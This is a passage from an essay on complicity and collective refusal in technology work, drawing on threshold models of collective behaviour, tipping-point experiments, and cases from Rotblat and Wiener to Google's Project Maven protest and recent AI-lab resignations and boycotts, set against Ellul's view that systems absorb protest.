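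On this view, a researcher cannot excuse herself on the grounds that her laboratory would lose only 0.03 per cent of its progress if she left, because she comes to work to help build the model. The case for calling a subscriber complicit is weaker, because she pays for help with her letters and need not share any aim with the company. Budolfson argues that if her payment has no expected effect on the company's revenue, she does not even support it in the way people usually mean when they call a customer complicit. That argument would not help the researcher, because her complicity comes from what she intends to take part in, however little the company gains from her.

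A person is complicit under Kutz's principle only if what the group does is wrong, and people disagree far more about whether building AI is wrong than about whether burning a city is. A researcher who sincerely believes that her laboratory makes a catastrophe less likely does not think she is taking part in a wrong, though she may be mistaken. Her colleague may believe that nobody should train the model they are working on, because it could kill a great many people, but carry on because somebody else would do it if he left. Even if he is right that he would be replaced, he is helping to do something he believes is wrong.

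## How single refusals spread, and how they are absorbed

Some people keep doing work they believe is wrong because everyone around them keeps working. A few might stop if they saw someone else stop. The effect of one resignation would then include the people who follow, and a calculation that considers only whether the first person will be replaced leaves them out.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people mill around a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join, those two are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

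Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The same rule produces both results. If r people have joined so far, everyone with a threshold of r or lower will have joined by the next round, for a total of F(r) people. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. The second crowd stops at one person because only that person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

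Granovetter thought the model also applied to strikes, and he expected teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds than teachers with secure jobs. An AI engineer whose visa depends on her employer probably has a higher threshold than a colleague who is already rich. Someone who refuses unilaterally has a threshold of zero, and someone who will refuse only if others do has a higher one. A person who meets Ellul's stricter standard would refuse alone, so she can start a movement that more cautious people will join. She can't tell in advance whether she will end up with 99 companions or none.

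Real people don't follow their thresholds as exactly as the people in Granovetter's model do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that his article did not test the model against evidence, and they simulated people who sometimes act a little too early or too late. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from a population with an average threshold of 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, nearly everybody joined in about a quarter of the groups, and the others stalled. When people made occasional errors, about 3 per cent of the time on average, every group reached full participation, because somebody eventually joined before their threshold was reached and prompted others to follow. Groups of ten remained unpredictable. So a refusal that has stalled in a large company may still restart, at least if many of the staff are already fairly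 willing.

Granovetter's model leaves out an employer's ability to replace people who refuse. His rioters stay where others can see them, but an engineer who resigns is no longer visible to her colleagues. Her employer has lost someone with a low threshold for refusing and can choose a successor with a high one. A series of resignations may therefore make the next refusal less likely to spread, whereas strikers who keep their jobs remain visible to their colleagues.

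### A committed quarter

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a small group can overturn an established habit. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired group members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both partners typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on a single name.

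The researchers then added confederates, who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. They ran five pairs of groups, with confederates making up less than 25 per cent of one group in each pair and at least 25 per cent of the other. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 per cent were using it. In one pair, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

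Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* quotes Centola as saying that a minority of 24 per cent has little visible effect, which can dishearten campaigners who don't know how close they are to succeeding. But he and his colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. In their model, it depends partly on how many past rounds people remember, and a smaller minority is enough when people remember fewer. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which concerns similar naming games between AI systems, cites theoretical estimates from 10 to 40 per cent and real cases in which 0.3 per cent seemed to be enough.

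A naming game is weak evidence about technology with large profits at stake. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they were paid to agree. Once enough people used the new name, everyone else could earn more by switching to it. AI companies often face the opposite incentive. If nine laboratories out of ten stop selling a product, the tenth can take all their customers, so each new refusal increases the reward for continuing to sell.

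Also, nobody owned the old name or spent money defending it. The confederates were working for the researchers, so they gave up nothing by persisting, and nobody could sack them. Centola and colleagues simulated people biased towards the old convention and found that a slightly larger minority could still overturn it, but a mild bias is very different from an investment of billions of dollars.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) came closer to real conditions in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, where they studied groups in which people incurred a penalty for breaking with the majority. They report that a threshold model correctly predicted what happened in 96 per cent of the groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high and so kept norms that were bad for them. Laboratory staff may do something similar if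 they mock colleagues who express doubts.

These experiments are more useful for predicting what people in a profession consider normal. Whether researchers respect someone who works on weapons, or whether teachers assume that software will do the marking, is partly a convention, and a committed quarter of the staff might well change it, though changing what a company sells is harder.

### Two scientists who refused alone

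The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Rotblat went back to England before Christmas. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

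Rotblat's refusal had almost no chance to spread. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), security officials had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, and he was not allowed to tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that few others at the laboratory asked whether they should continue, since Germany was close to defeat and Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Perhaps some of them would have left if they had known why he did. The project tested its first bomb about seven months after his departure, and Rotblat did not tell the full story until forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985).

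Rotblat had more influence through what he did next. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss nuclear weapons in private. Historians give these meetings some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His departure in 1944 did not meet Ellul's stricter standard of non-power, because he would probably have stayed if Germany had been close to making a bomb, but few people who kept to a stricter principle have done as much.

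When a researcher at the aircraft company Boeing asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, Wiener refused and made his refusal public. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *The Atlantic* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He also promised not to publish any future work that militarists might misuse. Albert Einstein publicly agreed with him.

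Hardly anyone followed them. Wiener admitted in the letter that Boeing could get the old paper elsewhere, so he was protesting only as a matter of form. His skills were scarce, but he had already shared the ideas that the missile designers wanted. Other mathematicians developed them, and the armed forces paid for much of the later research in the field he had founded. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, leader of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automatic factories and offer his help. Wiener seems to have understood that he needed an organisation, but little came of the approach.

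In 2006, a refusal by two doctors helped to halt executions in California. The state was about to execute Michael Morales that February, and a judge had allowed it to use its usual drugs only if an expert made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend but withdrew a few hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The judge offered another method, but the state could not find a licensed professional willing to carry it out. It postponed the execution and has not executed anyone since, although later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium in 2019 also contributed. The two doctors were hard to replace because the judge required somebody with their training and because medical associations tell their members not to take part in executions. Wiener's skills were also scarce, but no such rules supported his refusal.

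### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google's employees changed their employer's policy, which neither the physicist nor the mathematician had managed to do. Google had a contract for Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to design AI for weapons.

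This refusal did spread. The same summer, employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote to their managers about contracts with immigration authorities and the police. Google's pledge also affected its later decisions. In October, the company cited its principles when it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $10 billion.

But Project Maven continued without Google. Other companies took over the work, including Palantir, which builds data systems for governments, and Maven became one of the American military's main tools for finding targets. Google's managers also became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 they dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, which must have raised the remaining employees' thresholds for joining a protest.

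In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, a little under seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI research, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The employees had kept a very capable company out of weapons work for most of that time, which is an achievement, but the company could withdraw the promise they had won whenever it liked.

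### Resignations and boycotts since 2024

Unlike Rotblat, who could not explain his resignation, people who resign from AI laboratories now usually say why. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril. It was very widely read, but he did not ask Anthropic to do anything specific, and the company carried on. In the same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained her objections in *The New York Times*, but OpenAI kept the advertisements.

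Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier resignation from OpenAI, in 2024, achieved more. When he left, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said that it would not enforce them. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies then published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. Kokotajlo did not slow OpenAI's research in any obvious way, but he made it easier for others to speak, which in Granovetter's terms means that he lowered their thresholds.

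Customers have forced a few concessions too. In April 2025 the head of Duolingo, the language-learning app, announced that the company would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry users deleted the app, and some gave up years-long streaks of daily practice. He softened his language within weeks, but the company kept its plans, and that summer it had about 40 per cent more daily users than a year earlier.

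A larger boycott followed in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using the company's models. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The next day, nearly four times as many Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones as the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned a week later. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added wording against domestic surveillance, but OpenAI kept the contract.

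Many of the people who left ChatGPT installed Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Those who wanted to support a company that had refused something succeeded, but any who wanted people to rely less on AI had only changed suppliers.

### The Aquitaine coast

Ellul took part in a refusal that was more successful than any of these boycotts. In 1967 the French government set up a body called the MIACA to develop the Atlantic coast south of the Gironde estuary. Rognon describes its projects as pharaonic and says they would have turned the coast into a second French Riviera, which is heavily built up. Charbonneau, a retired geography teacher, and Ellul, who taught the history of institutions, organised a committee to oppose them. Neither had a scarce skill that the builders needed, but they knew the region well and persisted for years, and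 a good part of the shore remains free of concrete.

It is hard to say how much of this Charbonneau and Ellul brought about, because Rognon admires Ellul and there were other causes. The oil crisis of 1973 made large resorts harder to finance, the state already owned much of the forest behind the beaches, and some of the planners also wanted to protect the landscape. Later national decisions helped preserve the coast too. In 1975 the government created an agency that buys shoreline to protect it, and a 1986 law forbids most new building within 100 metres of the sea outside towns. Both men are now dead, but a developer who wanted to revive the old plans would still have to get round that law.

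The campaign fits some of Ellul's political ideas better than others. In The Ellul Forum's *The Politics of Jacques Ellul* (2006), Patrick Troude-Chastenet explains that in the 1930s the two friends wanted to change society through small, self-managed local groups. They organised camps in the Pyrenees and hoped these groups would spread like a contagion, which is roughly how refusal spreads in Granovetter's model. A local committee defending a local shore closely resembles the kind of group they wanted.

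Yet in *The Political Illusion* (1965) Ellul wrote that it was important "never to permit oneself to ask the state to help us". The MIACA's opponents could win only if the state changed its plans, and laws have protected the coast since. Ellul could say that asking a government to leave something alone is different from asking it for help. That distinction is fair for the campaign but less convincing for the 1986 law, which needs officials and courts to enforce it.

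### How a system digests protest

In 1972, just before the coastal campaign, Ellul argued that protest usually strengthens what it opposes. He was writing about the American counterculture, the young people of the 1960s who rejected careers, consumption and war. According to Rognon, he held that the technical system had completely absorbed this movement and needed the relief that such protest provided to reproduce itself.

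Rognon supports the first part of this claim by pointing out that many transhumanists came out of that same counterculture. Stewart Brand's career shows how the change could happen. In 1968 he started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which told people living in communes where to find useful tools and books. His readers wanted to escape large organisations, and by the 1980s he and many of them saw the personal computer as a way to do so. Their wish to be free of the technical society had become a reason to buy its newest product. Advertisers similarly learned to sell cars and soft drinks as acts of rebellion.

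Even a refusal that wins outright can be absorbed. Resistance to conscription helped persuade the American government to abolish it in 1973. Nobody has been drafted since, which is a great gain for those who would have been called up. But the army became professional, and the government could then fight long wars with much less opposition from students, who no longer feared being called up.

The second part of Ellul's claim, that the system needs protest, is more doubtful. Critics tell companies and governments what people dislike, which helps them correct mistakes before these become dangerous. The Soviet Union suppressed most of its critics and fell badly behind in computing, though it still built rockets and nuclear reactors. This is some evidence that criticism helps technical growth, but it doesn't come close to showing that growth would stop without it.

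Like Ellul's forecast about technique, the idea of absorption is hard to refute, because any change a protest brings about can count as the system adapting. Testing the idea requires saying in advance what would count as an unabsorbed refusal. Two reasonable conditions are that the thing people refused remains undone and that those who wanted to do it have not profited from the refusal. The Aquitaine campaign clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, since holidaymakers now pay to visit these beaches because they are unspoilt.

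The campaigners saved the one coast they had set out to save, and people can still walk along it today. This result is compatible with Ellul's theory of technique as a whole, since the developers presumably put their money into hotels elsewhere.

Ellul also described how opponents of a system can be absorbed by coming to resemble it. The Ellul Forum recalls his claim, first made in 1945, that Hitler had won the war because the democracies adopted total war and an all-powerful state to defeat him. This is a wild exaggeration, since Ellul himself criticised the French state in print for the next half century without going to prison. But the danger he describes is real on a smaller scale. Campaigners against addictive apps may begin by posting on social media because their audience is there. If they then test which headlines cause the most outrage and write only those, they are using the methods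 they object to.

Ellul did not always believe that the system would absorb every protest. In 1982, ten years after he had dismissed the counterculture, he placed his hopes in fringe groups that included ecologists, feminists and "new hippies". He soon lost this hope too, but his change of mind suggests that he was describing a tendency he feared rather than a law he had established.

### What protects a refusal from absorption

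Scarce skills seem to help a refusal less than one might expect. Skilled people can delay a project by refusing when nobody else is able or willing to do the work, as in California, but Rotblat and Wiener were both exceptionally able and their projects went on without them. The people who defended the Aquitaine coast had no such skills. An engineer's ability is therefore not a reliable guide to whether her refusal will matter.

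Publicity matters much more if a refusal is to spread, because people can respond only to refusals they know about. Publicity doesn't require anyone to resign. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 kept their jobs, and each could see how many others shared the same concern. They could go further with a pledge that took effect only when, say, 500 colleagues had signed it, so that nobody would have to refuse alone or with only a few others. Such a pledge would be conditional restraint, not non-power, but its organiser would probably have to be someone willing to act before almost anyone else had.

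Organisation matters because newspapers lose interest in a resignation within days. In *The Political Illusion*, Ellul called for associations so independent of the state that they could reject its pressures, its controls "and even its gifts". Google's employees were not that independent of Google, which paid their salaries and owned the systems they worked on. An outside union or professional body could have supported the dismissed employees and kept pressing for the pledge after the original signatories had moved on. Many such bodies have become bureaucracies, however, a tendency Ellul would have pointed out.

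A rule can preserve what a refusal achieved after the refusers have gone, but only if the people it restrains cannot easily repeal it. Google's managers could delete their promise about weapons without asking anyone, whereas a French developer who wants a weaker coastal law has to persuade parliament, and a future parliament may agree.

All of this is based on a few famous cases, which are unlikely to be typical. Most people who refuse never become known, and Rotblat might have been one of them if he had not written his article. Some unknown refusals must have failed completely. Others may have succeeded so early that nobody built the technology, leaving historians nothing to write about.
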